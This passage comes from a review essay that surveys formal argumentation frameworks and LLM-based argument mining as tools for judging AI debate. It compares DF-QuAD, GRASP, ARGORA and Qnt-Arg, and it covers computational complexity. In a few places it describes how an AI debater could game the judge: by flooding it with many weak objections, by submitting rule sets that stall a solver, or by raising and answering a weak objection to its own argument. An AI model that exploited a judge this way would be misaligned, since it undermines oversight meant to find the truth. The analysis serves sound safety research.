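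Prakken and de Winter find a similar problem in a graph with probabilities. Anthony Hunter, a researcher in formal argumentation, gives a probability of 0.9 to the argument that a patient's symptoms indicate a cold. He gives 0.1 to the argument that influenza is a possible diagnosis because it is common at the moment. The influenza argument attacks the cold argument, but not the reverse. In Hunter's approach, an argument's probability is the probability that its premises are all true. Prakken and de Winter try several ways to write out the premises. If the influenza argument blocks the inference to a cold, the one-way attack makes sense, but both arguments have premises that are certainly true, so their probabilities should be 1. If the numbers are the proportions of such patients who have each illness, the conclusions contradict each other, so the attack should go both ways. The same statistics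 would also support a much stronger argument that the patient doesn't have influenza. Hunter therefore needs a better example, though one may exist.

### Counting defenders

Some abstract methods rank arguments by the shape of the graph. Davide Grossi and Sanjay Modgil propose that, other things being equal, an argument is better off with more defenders. Suppose two arguments each have a single attacker. One defender answers the first argument's attacker, and two answer the second's. Both arguments belong to the grounded extension, but Grossi and Modgil rank the second higher. Prakken and de Winter object that the first argument's defender might be beyond dispute while the second's two defenders are easy to attack, which would make the first argument more secure.

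Quantitative frameworks can partly address this by giving an indisputable defender a starting strength of 1. DF-QuAD can then rank one certain defender above two uncertain ones. In the bridge debate, A1 keeps its full 0.6 with one defender at 1, but drops to 0.557 with two defenders at 0.7. However, the starting strength only describes how much the judge trusts an argument now, and a trusted argument may still be open to attack later.

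Grossi and Modgil also cite an experiment by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues. Participants read that a car's battery wasn't working, so the car would halt. They then read the objection that someone had changed the battery that day, and the reply that the garage was closed. The reply restored only some of their confidence in the original conclusion, which matches the partial recovery that DF-QuAD gives.

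Prakken and de Winter suggest other explanations. The objection may have made participants think of other ways the conclusion could be wrong. Participants may also have treated the objection and the original premise as attacking each other, like m and A2 in the bridge debate, in which case the reply doesn't settle the matter. These explanations are plausible but untested, and Prakken and de Winter call for experiments that present the arguments in different ways. For now, the result is modest evidence for partial recovery within a single dispute. It doesn't support ranking unrelated arguments by how many defenders they have, because the participants never compared such arguments.

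### Three kinds of strength

Prakken (2024), in *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, argues that researchers often propose measures of strength without specifying what they are measuring. He distinguishes three kinds:

- **Logical strength** is how well an argument supports its conclusion. We can assess this from the argument alone, or in the context of a given set of counterarguments.
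- **Dialectical strength** is how well an argument can withstand further challenges in a critical discussion.
- **Rhetorical strength** is how well it persuades an audience.

Making an argument more persuasive can also expose it to more attacks. Suppose Debater A expects the calibration objection and mentions the recalibration log at the start. This may make A1 more persuasive, but it also lets Debater B question the log entry or the inference from it. Prakken notes that, for the same reason, officials often justify their decisions as sparingly as possible to reduce the risk of a successful appeal.

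To measure dialectical strength, we have to know which arguments could still be made. Earlier work on how graphs change often assumes that any new argument or attack can be added independently of the others. A structured theory rules out many of these additions. For instance, B1 contains the premise m, so in ASPIC+ anything that defeats m also defeats B1. A graph with an arrow to m and none to B1 can't come from any set of statements and rules. An abstract method could therefore count an addition as changing the verdict even though no debater could make it. Prakken therefore starts with a larger framework of possible arguments and only allows the debate to grow in ways that fit their structure.

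Defenders have begun to build such restrictions into abstract models. Johannes Wallner lets users specify constraints on how a graph may change. Anna Rapberger and Markus Ulbricht attach to each argument its conclusion and a list of the statements that would count against it. These determine the attacks without a full record of premises and rules. Prakken finds this promising, but points out that it omits the details needed to apply preferences. Rapberger and Ulbricht also assume that any potential argument can be added, and leave restrictions on which ones can be added to future work.

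Prakken's measure of dialectical strength violates most of the principles that other researchers have proposed for ranking arguments, such as the principle that an argument with no attackers always ranks above one that has some. His measure ignores how many objections opponents have actually made, partly because he doesn't want to reward debaters for making many bad ones. Defenders can reply that their principles concern a different kind of strength, and that an objection already made may be a good reason for less confidence. Prakken admits that it isn't easy to say whether the violations count against the principles or against his model.

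His worry about bad objections does apply to DF-QuAD. Twenty separate objections to A1, each with a strength of 0.05, combine to a strength of 0.64 and reduce A1's strength from 0.6 to 0.22. An AI debater could write twenty such objections in seconds.

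## What does the added structure cost?

A structured framework requires more work than an abstract one in two ways. Someone has to translate the debaters' words into premises and rules, and a computer has to build and evaluate the arguments that follow from them. Researchers have found ways to keep the computation manageable in many cases. Translation is the bigger problem, because the premises and rules can be well-formed and still misrepresent what a debater said.

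### Evaluating a graph of attacks

In *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, Dvořák and Dunne divide the computation into three stages: building the arguments and attacks, evaluating them, and drawing conclusions from the arguments that survive. An abstract framework involves only the middle stage, so it shows how much computation evaluation takes by itself.

Finding the grounded extension takes little computation. The step-by-step method from the bridge debate adds at least one argument in every round except the last, so a framework with n arguments needs at most n + 1 rounds. In each round, the computer goes through the attacks twice, once to mark the arguments that the current set attacks and once to find the arguments whose attackers are all marked. A framework with 1,000 arguments has at most a million attacks, so the method takes at most about two billion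 simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The method runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. *On the Intertranslatability of Argumentation Semantics* (2014) states that deciding whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension is P-hard. This makes it one of the hardest polynomial-time problems, so dividing the work among many processors probably wouldn't speed it up much.

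Preferred extensions take more computation because there can be so many of them. If a debate contains 20 separate pairs of arguments that attack each other, as A1 and B2 do, each preferred extension contains one argument from every pair, so there are 2²⁰ extensions, or just over a million. A judge can ask whether an argument belongs to at least one of them (credulous acceptance) or to all of them (sceptical acceptance).

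An argument is credulously accepted if at least one admissible set contains it. We can quickly check whether a given set is admissible, but n arguments have 2ⁿ possible sets, and no known method always avoids an exponential search. Credulous acceptance is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a framework. The puzzle has yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of several answers to be right.

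1. For each unknown, add the arguments "yes" and "no", which attack each other.
2. For each condition, add an argument that the condition fails. Every answer that would satisfy the condition attacks this argument.
3. Add an argument that all the conditions hold. Every argument from step 2 attacks it.

The argument from step 3 belongs to an admissible set exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for deciding credulous acceptance would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and every other problem in NP too. Dvořák and Dunne point out that people have studied some NP-complete problems for centuries without finding an efficient method.

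Sceptical acceptance is harder still. To show that an argument is not in every preferred extension, we have to find one that leaves it out. Checking that a candidate is preferred is itself hard, because we have to rule out every larger admissible set that contains it. The problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many searches are nested inside one another. Dvořák and Dunne warn that methods that work reasonably well on NP problems may not work as well at this level.

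These results describe the worst case. Dvořák, Järvisalo and colleagues (2014) solved hard problems on abstract frameworks by repeatedly calling a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to make a logical formula true, and their system outperformed the existing ones. A debate without loops avoids the difficulty, because all four kinds of extension then agree and the grounded method finds the answer. Strengths are also quick to calculate without loops, and *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) notes that the time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

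### A million arguments from 40 premises

Structured frameworks add a step for building arguments, and the number of arguments can grow very quickly. Suppose a bridge is safe if all its girders are sound, and each girder has passed both a scan and a load test. Passing either test is a defeasible reason to believe the girder is sound. An argument that the bridge is safe has to use one of the two tests for each girder, so every extra girder doubles the number of such arguments.

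| Girders | Premises | Rules | Arguments that the bridge is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 21 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 40 | 41 | 1,048,576 |

The number of attacks also grows. If Debater B shows that the scan of one girder was unreliable, that single objection attacks 524,288 arguments, half of those in the last row.

Rules that lead back to each other can make the number of arguments infinite. If p leads to q and q leads to p, each trip round the loop gives a longer argument. Ulbricht reports that the usual translation of assumption-based argumentation into an abstract framework can produce infinitely many arguments. *Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation* (2024) covers the broader non-flat version, in which rules can also have assumptions as their conclusions. The paper removes three kinds of redundant argument, including those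 that only establish an intermediate step. The remaining set is always finite but may still be exponentially large.

Real cases can produce far fewer arguments. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool and includes an encoding of *Popov v. Hayashi*, an American court case in which two men claimed the same baseball. The encoding's 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules produce 77 arguments, equal to the total number of facts, assumptions and rules, and 24 attacks. The tool evaluates the case in milliseconds. It still limits how many arguments it will build, so that a set of rules that generates too many can't stall it. An AI debate would need a similar limit, since a losing debater might gain from submitting such a set.

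### Solvers that skip the list

A computer doesn't have to list a million arguments built from 40 premises and 41 rules. In *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Lehtonen, Odekerken and colleagues work directly with sets of uncertain premises and defeasible rules. Each set stands for all the arguments someone could build from it. In the girder example, their method would record Debater B's objection once, against the rule for that scan, rather than once for every argument that uses the rule.

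This works under the last-link ordering because an argument that ends in a defeasible rule is only as strong as that rule. The solver can decide whether an attack on the rule's conclusion succeeds by comparing the attacking argument with the rule, ignoring how the rest of the target was built. As a result, ASPIC+ with last-link preferences falls into the same complexity classes as abstract frameworks. The grounded extension takes polynomial time, credulous acceptance under preferred semantics is NP-complete, and sceptical acceptance is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. These results are stated in terms of the size of the premises and rules, not the size of the much larger graph they generate.

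Under the weakest-link ordering, two arguments that end in the same rule can differ in strength because of what comes earlier in each. Lehtonen and colleagues prove that finding the grounded extension under this ordering is NP-hard, at least for one common way of comparing sets of rules. This is unfortunate for AI debate, because Modgil and Prakken suggest the weakest-link ordering for questions of fact. But particular cases of an NP-hard problem can still be easy. ABDA-NL, which uses another variant of the weakest-link ordering, handles all its built-in examples in milliseconds.

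Assumption-based argumentation is no harder than an abstract framework if it uses ordinary rules, has no preferences and has no rule whose conclusion is an assumption. To check whether a set of assumptions is admissible, we apply the rules to see which assumptions it attacks, including any of its own. We then discard the attacked assumptions and see whether the rest can attack the set. Both steps take polynomial time, so the only hard part is finding the right set. Adding preferences makes the problem harder, which it does not do in ASPIC+ under the last-link ordering.

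In classical logic, finding even one argument for a claim is hard. The premises must be consistent, and testing whether a set of statements can all be true is NP-complete. The premises must also entail the claim, and confirming that may require ruling out every possible counterexample. Checking a given argument is therefore already difficult, and finding one also requires choosing the premises. In ASPIC+, a computer can find out whether any argument for a claim exists by applying the rules until nothing new appears. ASPIC+ loses this advantage if the user adopts every classical entailment as a strict rule. The depth limit that D'Agostino and Modgil propose is one way to restore it.

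Drawing conclusions about claims also adds computation, which Dvořák and Stefan Woltran analysed in 2020. A computer can quickly check whether a given set of arguments is admissible. But if a judge lists the claims they accept about the bridge, the computer has to find an admissible set of arguments that establishes exactly those claims. With two possible arguments for each of 20 claims, there are again about a million combinations, and conflicts between the arguments may rule out most of them. Credulous acceptance of a single claim is easier to check, because the computer can test each argument for it in turn.

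Lehtonen and colleagues wrote their solver in answer set programming, a language in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a general-purpose program searches for one. The solver scaled much better than methods that generate all the arguments first. Lehtonen, Wallner and Järvisalo (2020) had earlier taken the same approach to ASPIC+ without preferences. Generating the graph can still be worthwhile. Ulbricht reports that, with suitable preparation, assumption-based argumentation without rules for assumptions translates into a graph of polynomial size. For some richer versions, many questions become easier once the graph exists, and a solver that builds it first is competitive with direct ones. A judge who wants to ask many questions about the same debate would need to build the graph only once.

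The newer solvers in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) also compute whether further information could change a claim's status, and which information is relevant to that status. They ran fast enough on real-world data for online use. A judge could use such a solver to decide when to stop a debate, a decision Irving and colleagues leave to the debaters. However, it can account only for information that someone has listed in advance as possible, and AI debaters may say something nobody expected.

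### Extracting arguments from text

All these programs start from arguments or rules that someone has already written down. AI debaters usually produce ordinary prose, and researchers now use language models to find the arguments in it, a task called argument mining.

In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) describe a system that first picks out the relevant statements and identifies the main conclusion. It then looks for statements that support or attack that conclusion, then for statements that support or attack those, and so on. Optional steps add unstated premises and distinguish attacks on a statement from attacks on an inference. They tested the system with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

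One person compared the system's graphs of 42 short textbook arguments with diagrams by the book's author. The system found the main conclusion in 92.5% of cases. It got 80.6% of the links between statements right, but this counts only arguments in which at least two statements matched the author's diagram. Its F1 score for finding the statements was 75.7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the system's statements that were correct with the share of the correct statements that it found. Many mismatches were harmless, as when the system kept together a sentence that the author had split in two. More seriously, the system sometimes merged a premise with the conclusion, and it couldn't handle a conclusion that the text left unstated.

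It did much worse on two standard collections that people had already annotated. The table gives its F1 scores for finding which statements are linked, alongside those of a system that Morio and colleagues trained for the task in 2022.

| Text | Pirozelli and colleagues, from raw text | Pirozelli and colleagues, given the correct statements | Morio and colleagues, from raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
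| Student essays | 0.4 | 22.9 | 55.7 |
| Abstracts of medical trials | 20.8 | 51.5 | 39.7 |

The score of 0.4 exaggerates the failure, because a statement counted as found only if its boundaries matched the annotation exactly. That rule doesn't explain the low score of 22.9 on the essays. A long AI debate would resemble the essays more than the textbook arguments, which are much shorter. Pirozelli and colleagues claim an improvement over the earlier system on medical abstracts, but the score they use for the comparison was obtained with the correct statements supplied, while the earlier system had to find the statements itself. They also noticed that the graphs varied considerably between runs. Newer models may do better than GPT-5.

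Their full system also doesn't allow loops, which is a serious limitation for debates. If it finds a loop, it merges the statements in it into one. Debaters who defend incompatible answers attack each other, as do m and A2 in the ASPIC+ version of the bridge debate. A graph without loops can't represent these mutual attacks, so it can't show the judge that the result depends on a preference. Textbook arguments usually come from one author, so a test on them would rarely expose this problem. The test also provides little evidence about attacks on inferences such as B1, because only eight of the 42 arguments contained one.

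Alfano and colleagues extract a quantitative framework from raw debate text. They set the starting strengths using both the probabilities the language model assigned to the words in its output and the strengths it states when prompted. They report that this gives a more meaningful spread of strengths than prompting alone. But a judge is supposed to use the starting strength to decide how far to trust a claim, and a model can be confident that a debater made the claim without having any evidence that it is true.

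### CAF-Gen and its reviewer

*CAF-Gen* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) starts from text that people have already annotated. The data are 402 student essays from the same collection that Pirozelli and colleagues had so much difficulty with, with 6,089 statements and 3,832 support or attack relations marked. CAF-Gen adds the information that Carneades requires, such as whether a statement is an ordinary premise or an exception, which proof standard applies to it, and which argument scheme each argument follows.

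One copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro creates the enriched version and another reviews it. If the reviewer finds an error, the creator tries again, for up to five rounds. The reviewer accepted 34.6% of the essays on the first attempt and 91.3% by the end. Of the problems it raised, 44.7% concerned inconsistent structure or invalid links, 38.9% the wrong argument scheme, and 9.4% the wrong proof standard.

The rise to 91.3% shows that the creator learned to satisfy the reviewer. We don't know whether 91.3% of the encodings are correct, because nobody has annotated the right schemes and proof standards on a large scale. Bąba and Chudziak compared ten first attempts with their final versions and preferred the final version every time. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and they judged it themselves.

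Bąba and Chudziak could compare the statements and relations with the original annotations. The accepted versions kept 99.1% of the original relations, but about a third of the relations in the output were new. They regard these as connections that the essays had left implicit. They examined ten essays in which the output differed from the original and liked the changes in eight.

In a debate, some of these changes would be errors. One essay claimed both that saving part of your earnings is essential and that there is no other choice than to save. CAF-Gen kept only the milder claim, and Bąba and Chudziak say that no information was lost. But an opponent could refute the stronger claim by naming one alternative to saving, and the encoding no longer contains the claim that this objection would attack. In another essay, CAF-Gen built an argument from statements that the writer had not connected.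 This may improve an essay, but in a debate it would credit one side with an argument it never made.

### What a checker can check

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, later tested how reliable an AI reviewer is. They took 112 short texts with human-made argument graphs and created 404 defective graphs by inserting one defect at a time: a missing field, a duplicate label, a reference to something that didn't exist, or a circle of supports. They compared Gemini 3.7 Flash as the reviewer with a program that checks the same properties by fixed rules.

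The AI reviewer caught every duplicate label and broken reference, 97% of the circles, and 93% of the missing fields in all three runs. But it flagged defects in 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and it changed its verdict on 6.2% of those 112 when given the same input again. The program made none of these mistakes and took about a millisecond per graph, while the AI reviewer took almost three seconds.

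The reviewer raised false alarms more often on graphs that contained exceptions (13.8%) than on the rest (5.6%). It sometimes treated a statement that blocks an argument as one that supports it. In the bridge debate, this mistake would turn Debater B's objection about sensor 3 into a point in favour of the bridge. The experiment used a different model from CAF-Gen, but it gives some reason to suspect that CAF-Gen's reviewer also rejected some good encodings.

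A program can check only what someone has specified. When Bąba and Chudziak asked the same model to produce enriched graphs, it always chose a permitted statement type and proof standard, because the format listed the options. But the format allowed any text as the name of an argument scheme, and 24 of the 112 graphs contained a scheme that doesn't exist.

Bąba and Chudziak propose that programs check the format of every graph and that a solver then check whether its main claim survives. They haven't tested the solver stage. That stage makes sense for an essay, where the writer is defending the main claim, so an encoding that defeats it is probably wrong. In a debate, a defeated claim may simply mean that one side lost. No exact tool can check whether the graph matches the text, so Bąba and Chudziak leave that to AI reviewers and finally to people. Their experiment didn't test how well reviewers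 do this either, because all the defects they inserted were in the format.

### Where an unfaithful translation would show up

ABDA-NL uses the language model only to answer questions about the case and translate plain English into formal statements. A symbolic engine, a program that follows fixed rules, builds the arguments and attacks and works out which conclusions the grounded semantics accepts.

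Suppose a user wants to add a rule:

1. The user describes the rule in plain English.
2. The model proposes a formal version, using existing symbols where it can.
3. A program rejects malformed proposals, such as those that refer to a rule that doesn't exist. The model gets three attempts.
4. A second call to a model looks for mismatches between the request and the proposal. Its comments are only advice.
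5. The user sees the proposal in formal notation and as a sentence such as "IF … THEN NORMALLY …", then applies it, refines it or cancels.
6. The engine recalculates every conclusion.

Fixed templates generate the sentence in step 5, so the model can misdescribe a rule it wrote only by giving a new symbol a misleading description. The user must then decide whether the formal rule means what they intended. That is reasonable when users are encoding their own statements, because they know what they meant, but in an AI debate the judge would be checking translations of someone else's statements.

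Suppose a model translates the bridge debate into ASPIC+ and makes one of the mistakes below. The judge trusts Debater A's evidence about sensor 3 more than Debater B's word, so a correct encoding accepts A1.

| Mistake | Does a format check catch it? | What happens to A1 |
|---|---|---|
| B1 uses a premise that the encoding never declares. | yes | no result until someone fixes it |
| A2 concludes "recalibrated", a new symbol with no declared connection to m. | no | rejected, because A2 no longer answers B1 |
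| B1 concludes that the bridge is unsafe. | no | accepted |
| A2 starts from the premise that sensor 3 was in calibration, and the log entry is missing. | no | accepted |

Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that two runs may translate the same request differently, with one reusing an existing statement and the other introducing a new one. The "recalibrated" mistake could arise this way. The rule would read well as a sentence, and the judge might notice the mistake only because A1 unexpectedly fell.

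In the last two rows, the verdict is right, so the judge has no reason to look for a mistake. But if A2 later failed, the framework could accept that the bridge is unsafe, which Debater B never claimed. And if the log entry is missing, Debater B can't object that sensor 3 took its readings before the recalibration, because the encoding no longer contains the inference from the log that this objection would attack. In both cases, the formal argument is valid by the rules of ASPIC+ but isn't the argument the debater made. The judge can discover this only by comparing the encoding with the transcript.

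Even a careful human encoder can make such a mistake. Alfano and colleagues use an example debate in which the greens say that a carbon tax reduces emissions, and conservatives reply that it raises costs for households and firms. Alfano and colleagues record the reply as an attack on the greens' claim. But higher costs don't contradict lower emissions, and may even be how the tax lowers them. The conservatives are attacking the proposal to introduce the tax, which doesn't appear in the graph as an argument. Under the quadratic energy semantics, the recorded attack reduces the strength of the greens' claim about emissions.

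The debaters might be best placed to catch such errors, since each has a reason to object when a translation favours the other side. Debater A would soon complain that A2 was no longer a reply to B1. But the two sides would then be arguing about what an ordinary English sentence means, and the judge would have to settle that before the framework could help.

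## Do argument frameworks make automated judges more accurate?

Argument graphs have made language-model judges slightly more accurate in some tests and much less accurate in others. Writing out the premises of each reasoning step has produced larger gains, but the best evidence comes from mathematics, where a step either follows from earlier steps or doesn't. Both methods usually require extra calls to a model, which can improve accuracy by themselves, so it matters whether each experiment controlled for these calls.

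Researchers also measure different things. Some compare a judge's answer with the truth, while others compare it with an audience's verdict, the output of a formula or the answers of other judges. AI debate needs a judge that finds the truth, and a judge can do well on the other measures without finding the truth.

### Do language models already follow the formulas?

A separate formula for weighing attacks and supports would add little if language models already weighed them in the same way. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 19 debates from DebatePedia, a collection of arguments for and against various proposals, and on the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. Earlier researchers had recorded the attacks and supports in each debate as a graph. Four models received only the arguments, as a numbered list in chronological order, and ranked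 them by strength. The study compared their rankings with those that QuAD, the formula that preceded DF-QuAD, calculated from the graph.

They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With a plain instruction, the average was 0.11 on both sets of debates. The best prompt included three worked examples that listed the attacks and supports before ranking the arguments. It raised the average to 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play. With the same prompt, the models did worse on longer debates, reaching 0.43 on the act with 11 arguments, 0.28 on the act with 33, and 0.33 on the act with 39. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may follow the formula more closely.

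A model could judge well and still have a low correlation with QuAD, because QuAD started every argument at 0.5 regardless of what it said. An absurd argument that nobody answered kept its 0.5 and could rank above a good argument that had drawn an objection. The models were instructed to consider logical strength as well as attacks and supports, so a model that marked down the absurd argument was following the instruction, but doing so lowered its correlation. Sanayei and colleagues chose QuAD partly because its principles match how people judge arguments. That supports the way QuAD combines strengths, but it doesn't justify starting every argument at the same strength.

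### Judges that agree with one another

Different models often disagree about the same debate. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) had language models write 300 debates on 50 motions and asked six models to rank the arguments in each. On average, two of the six models put about two thirds of the pairs of arguments in the same order, while random rankings would agree on half.

GRASP replaces the single ranking with many small questions. The judge scores how strongly each argument attacks each of the others, which takes 380 scores for a debate with 20 arguments. A formula then calculates the strengths:

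strength = (1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack)

Attack is the total strength of the argument's attackers, each multiplied by its attack score. Defence is the total strength of the arguments that attack those attackers, each multiplied by the scores of the two attacks that connect it to the argument. The program repeats the calculation until the strengths stop changing. With this method, two judges agreed on the order of about 81% of pairs of arguments. In one debate, judges who ranked the arguments directly placed an argument for requiring search warrants anywhere from 5th to 20th. Under GRASP, five judges placed it first and one placed it second.

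Agreement among judges matters because a verdict that depends on which model is judging is partly arbitrary. But agreement doesn't show that the judges are accurate, since they would also agree perfectly if they all ranked arguments alphabetically. Misra and colleagues intend GRASP to measure how well an argument withstands the attacks made in the debate. They don't claim that it measures truth or persuasiveness, and its scores didn't correlate with people's ratings of how convincing the arguments were.

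Oddly, this scoring can make an argument stronger than if no one had attacked it. Suppose both attacks in the bridge debate have a score of 1. A2 has no attackers, so its strength is 1. B1 has one attacker and drops to 0.5. A1 gets 1.6 / 1.5, or about 1.07. A1 is therefore stronger than it would have been if Debater B had never objected, and it ranks above A2 even though it depends on A2. A debater could exploit this by raising a weak objection to its own argument and then answering it.

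The agreement may come less from the formula than from asking hundreds of narrow questions and adding up the answers, which tends to cancel out random errors in individual answers. Misra and colleagues also gave the judges GRASP's definition of strength and asked them to rank the whole debate with it in mind. Agreement rose slightly when the arguments were unconnected but almost disappeared in debates where the sides took turns, so the definition alone is not enough.

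### Graphs that choose an answer

ArgLLM (Freedman et al., 2025) uses a graph of arguments to reach a verdict on a claim. A language model writes arguments for and against the claim, and can then write arguments for and against those. The model also estimates how strong each argument is, and a formula such as DF-QuAD calculates the final strength of the claim.

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim et al., 2026) extends this idea to questions with several possible answers. Three copies of a model act as experts, and each gives an answer and a main argument for it. The experts then add arguments that support or attack the main ones, and another copy of the model assigns the starting strengths. ARGORA leaves out arguments that closely repeat earlier ones, which reduces the double counting that DF-QuAD is prone to. It then picks the answer whose main argument has the highest final strength. A model that has read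 a summary of the discussion, but not the graph, can overrule this answer under certain conditions.

Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with GPT-4o-mini on seven sets of questions with known answers. They compared it with a single answer and a majority vote among three answers, each with and without a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the best of these four results for each set, which makes the comparison demanding because nobody could know in advance which of the four would do best.

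| Questions | Number | Best simpler method (%) | ARGORA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 500 | 61.8 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 500 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 500 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 250 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| MuSR (locating objects) | 256 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| MuSR (assigning people to teams) | 250 | 54.8 | 56.4 |

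Most of the differences are small. ARGORA answered nine more questions correctly on MMLU-Pro and one fewer on GPQA Diamond. The exception is TruthfulQA, where it answered 28 more correctly. These questions can lead a model to repeat a popular falsehood, so an objection from another expert may help.

Jin and colleagues matched the number of votes to the number of experts, but ARGORA also calls the model to write and score the additional arguments, so the table can't show how much the graph contributes. A more useful comparison within ARGORA is between the main argument with the highest starting strength and the one that is strongest after DF-QuAD. On six of the seven sets, the calculation changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. This is some evidence that the graph helps, although it doesn't separate the effect of the formula from that of the additional arguments.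 The final overruling step made a difference of at most two questions on any set.

Jin and colleagues also describe a case in which ARGORA correctly classified a report of a ransomware attack as fabricated, while two larger models classified it as real. The test contained only this one report, so a system that labelled every report fabricated would also have passed.

Unlike a majority vote, a graph lets a judge check how much the result depends on a single argument. ARGORA can cut that argument's link to the rest of the graph and recalculate the result. In the bridge debate, cutting A2's link to B1 would show the judge how much A1's strength depends on the calibration log. This check explains how the calculation reached its answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer is right.

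### Predicting who won a debate

ARGORA writes its own arguments, whereas the judge of an AI debate has to evaluate other speakers' arguments. Han and colleagues tested a task closer to the judge's. They assembled 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates from six sources, each on whether a particular outcome occurred, and removed any mention of the results from the transcripts.

The system they designed for these debates, called Qnt-Arg, works as follows:

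1. For each speaker, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes an argument for or against the outcome, using that speaker's statements.
2. For each speaker, it then writes one argument that supports an argument from step 1 and one that attacks an argument from step 1. Han and colleagues call this depth two.
3. It scores how good each argument is and, separately, how strong its link to its target is.
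4. A second model, Perplexity Decider, reads the debate and estimates the probability of the outcome. This estimate, called the prior, becomes the outcome's starting strength.
5. A version of DF-QuAD that takes account of the link scores calculates the outcome's final strength. Qnt-Arg answers "yes" if it is at least 0.5.

| Source | What the label records | DeepSeek alone (%) | Decider alone (%) | Qnt-Arg (%) |
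|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change My View, an online forum | whether a reply changed the original poster's mind | 68.5 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| DebateArt, a debating website | whether the side in favour won | 70.2 | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| CEDAR, a set of Chinese debates | whether the affirmative side won | 58.3 | 66.5 | 67.9 |
| Intelligence Squared, public debates | whether the side in favour gained more audience support | 59.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
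| US Supreme Court hearings | whether the petitioner won | 77.0 | 76.6 | 81.0 |
| Wikipedia deletion discussions | what the editors decided | 97.4 | 97.8 | 97.8 |

These labels record who won, who persuaded the audience or what a group decided, not which side was right. One Intelligence Squared debate was about whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport. Two of the arguments in Qnt-Arg's graph were doubts about whether emotional anecdotes would win over undecided voters. They helped raise the strength of the correct outcome from 0.492 to 0.526, which changed the answer from wrong to right. The two arguments are good reasoning about an audience, but they have no bearing on whether sport should accept such drugs. If a false answer is more persuasive, a judge that is good at predicting winners will choose it, which is the failure AI debate is supposed to prevent.

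The overall results at depth two still show which parts of the system help:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, direct answer | 74.38 |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 76.44 |
| Decider, direct answer | 76.99 |
| ArgLLM | 64.64 |
| DeepSeek reads the generated arguments | 73.92 |
| DeepSeek reads the arguments, the graph, the scores and the Decider's estimate | 75.07 |
| Qnt-Arg, outcome starts at 0.5 | 74.75 |
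| Qnt-Arg, DeepSeek supplies the prior | 75.30 |
| Qnt-Arg, Decider supplies the prior | 78.41 |

Qnt-Arg's advantage over DeepSeek comes mostly from the Decider. When the outcome has a prior of 0.5, so that only the arguments can move it, accuracy is 74.75%, barely better than DeepSeek's direct answer and worse than a majority vote among five of its answers. Using DeepSeek's own estimate as the prior gives 75.30%, and replacing it with the Decider's adds 3.1 points. The graph adds about 0.9 points to DeepSeek's direct answer and 1.4 points to the Decider's.

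Those 1.4 points amount to 31 questions. The accuracies for each source imply that 22 of them were about the Supreme Court. DeepSeek with a majority vote did even better on Supreme Court questions, at 83.6%. Some of the gain may come from combining two models, since DeepSeek writes and scores the arguments that adjust the Decider's estimate. But when Han and colleagues averaged the two models' direct estimates, the result was less accurate than Qnt-Arg, so combining models probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

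The graph is most useful when the Decider is unsure. Under DF-QuAD, an outcome that starts at 0.55 drops below 0.5 if its attackers outweigh its supporters by more than about 0.09, while one that starts at 0.9 needs a difference of more than 0.44. When the Decider was at least 80% confident, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones. The remaining questions must account for a net gain of about 39 correct answers. A judge might do better by using the graph only when the Decider is unsure.

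The strongest evidence for formal computation is that DF-QuAD did better than a model given the same graph. DeepSeek received the arguments, the links, all the scores and the Decider's estimate, and was right 75.07% of the time. DF-QuAD reached 78.41% from the same information. DeepSeek could have scored 76.99% by repeating the Decider's answers, so it must have overturned more correct answers than incorrect ones.

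It is harder to tell whether seeing a graph helps a model judge. DeepSeek was right 73.92% of the time when it read the generated arguments as text and 75.07% when it had the graph as well, but the graph condition also included the Decider's estimate. With only the arguments from step 1, accuracy was slightly higher with text (75.07%) than with the graph (74.84%).

ArgLLM scored almost ten points lower than DeepSeek did when asked directly. A simplified Qnt-Arg, which starts the outcome at 0.5 and gives each argument and its link a single score, is similar to ArgLLM but reached 72.37%. The main remaining difference is that Qnt-Arg bases its arguments on what the speakers said, while ArgLLM asks for arguments for and against the outcome without basing them on the speakers' words. Most of ArgLLM's shortfall therefore seems to come from the arguments it starts with. The comparison is also somewhat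 unfair to ArgLLM because it was designed to verify claims, not to predict who won a debate.

### Marking which evidence stands

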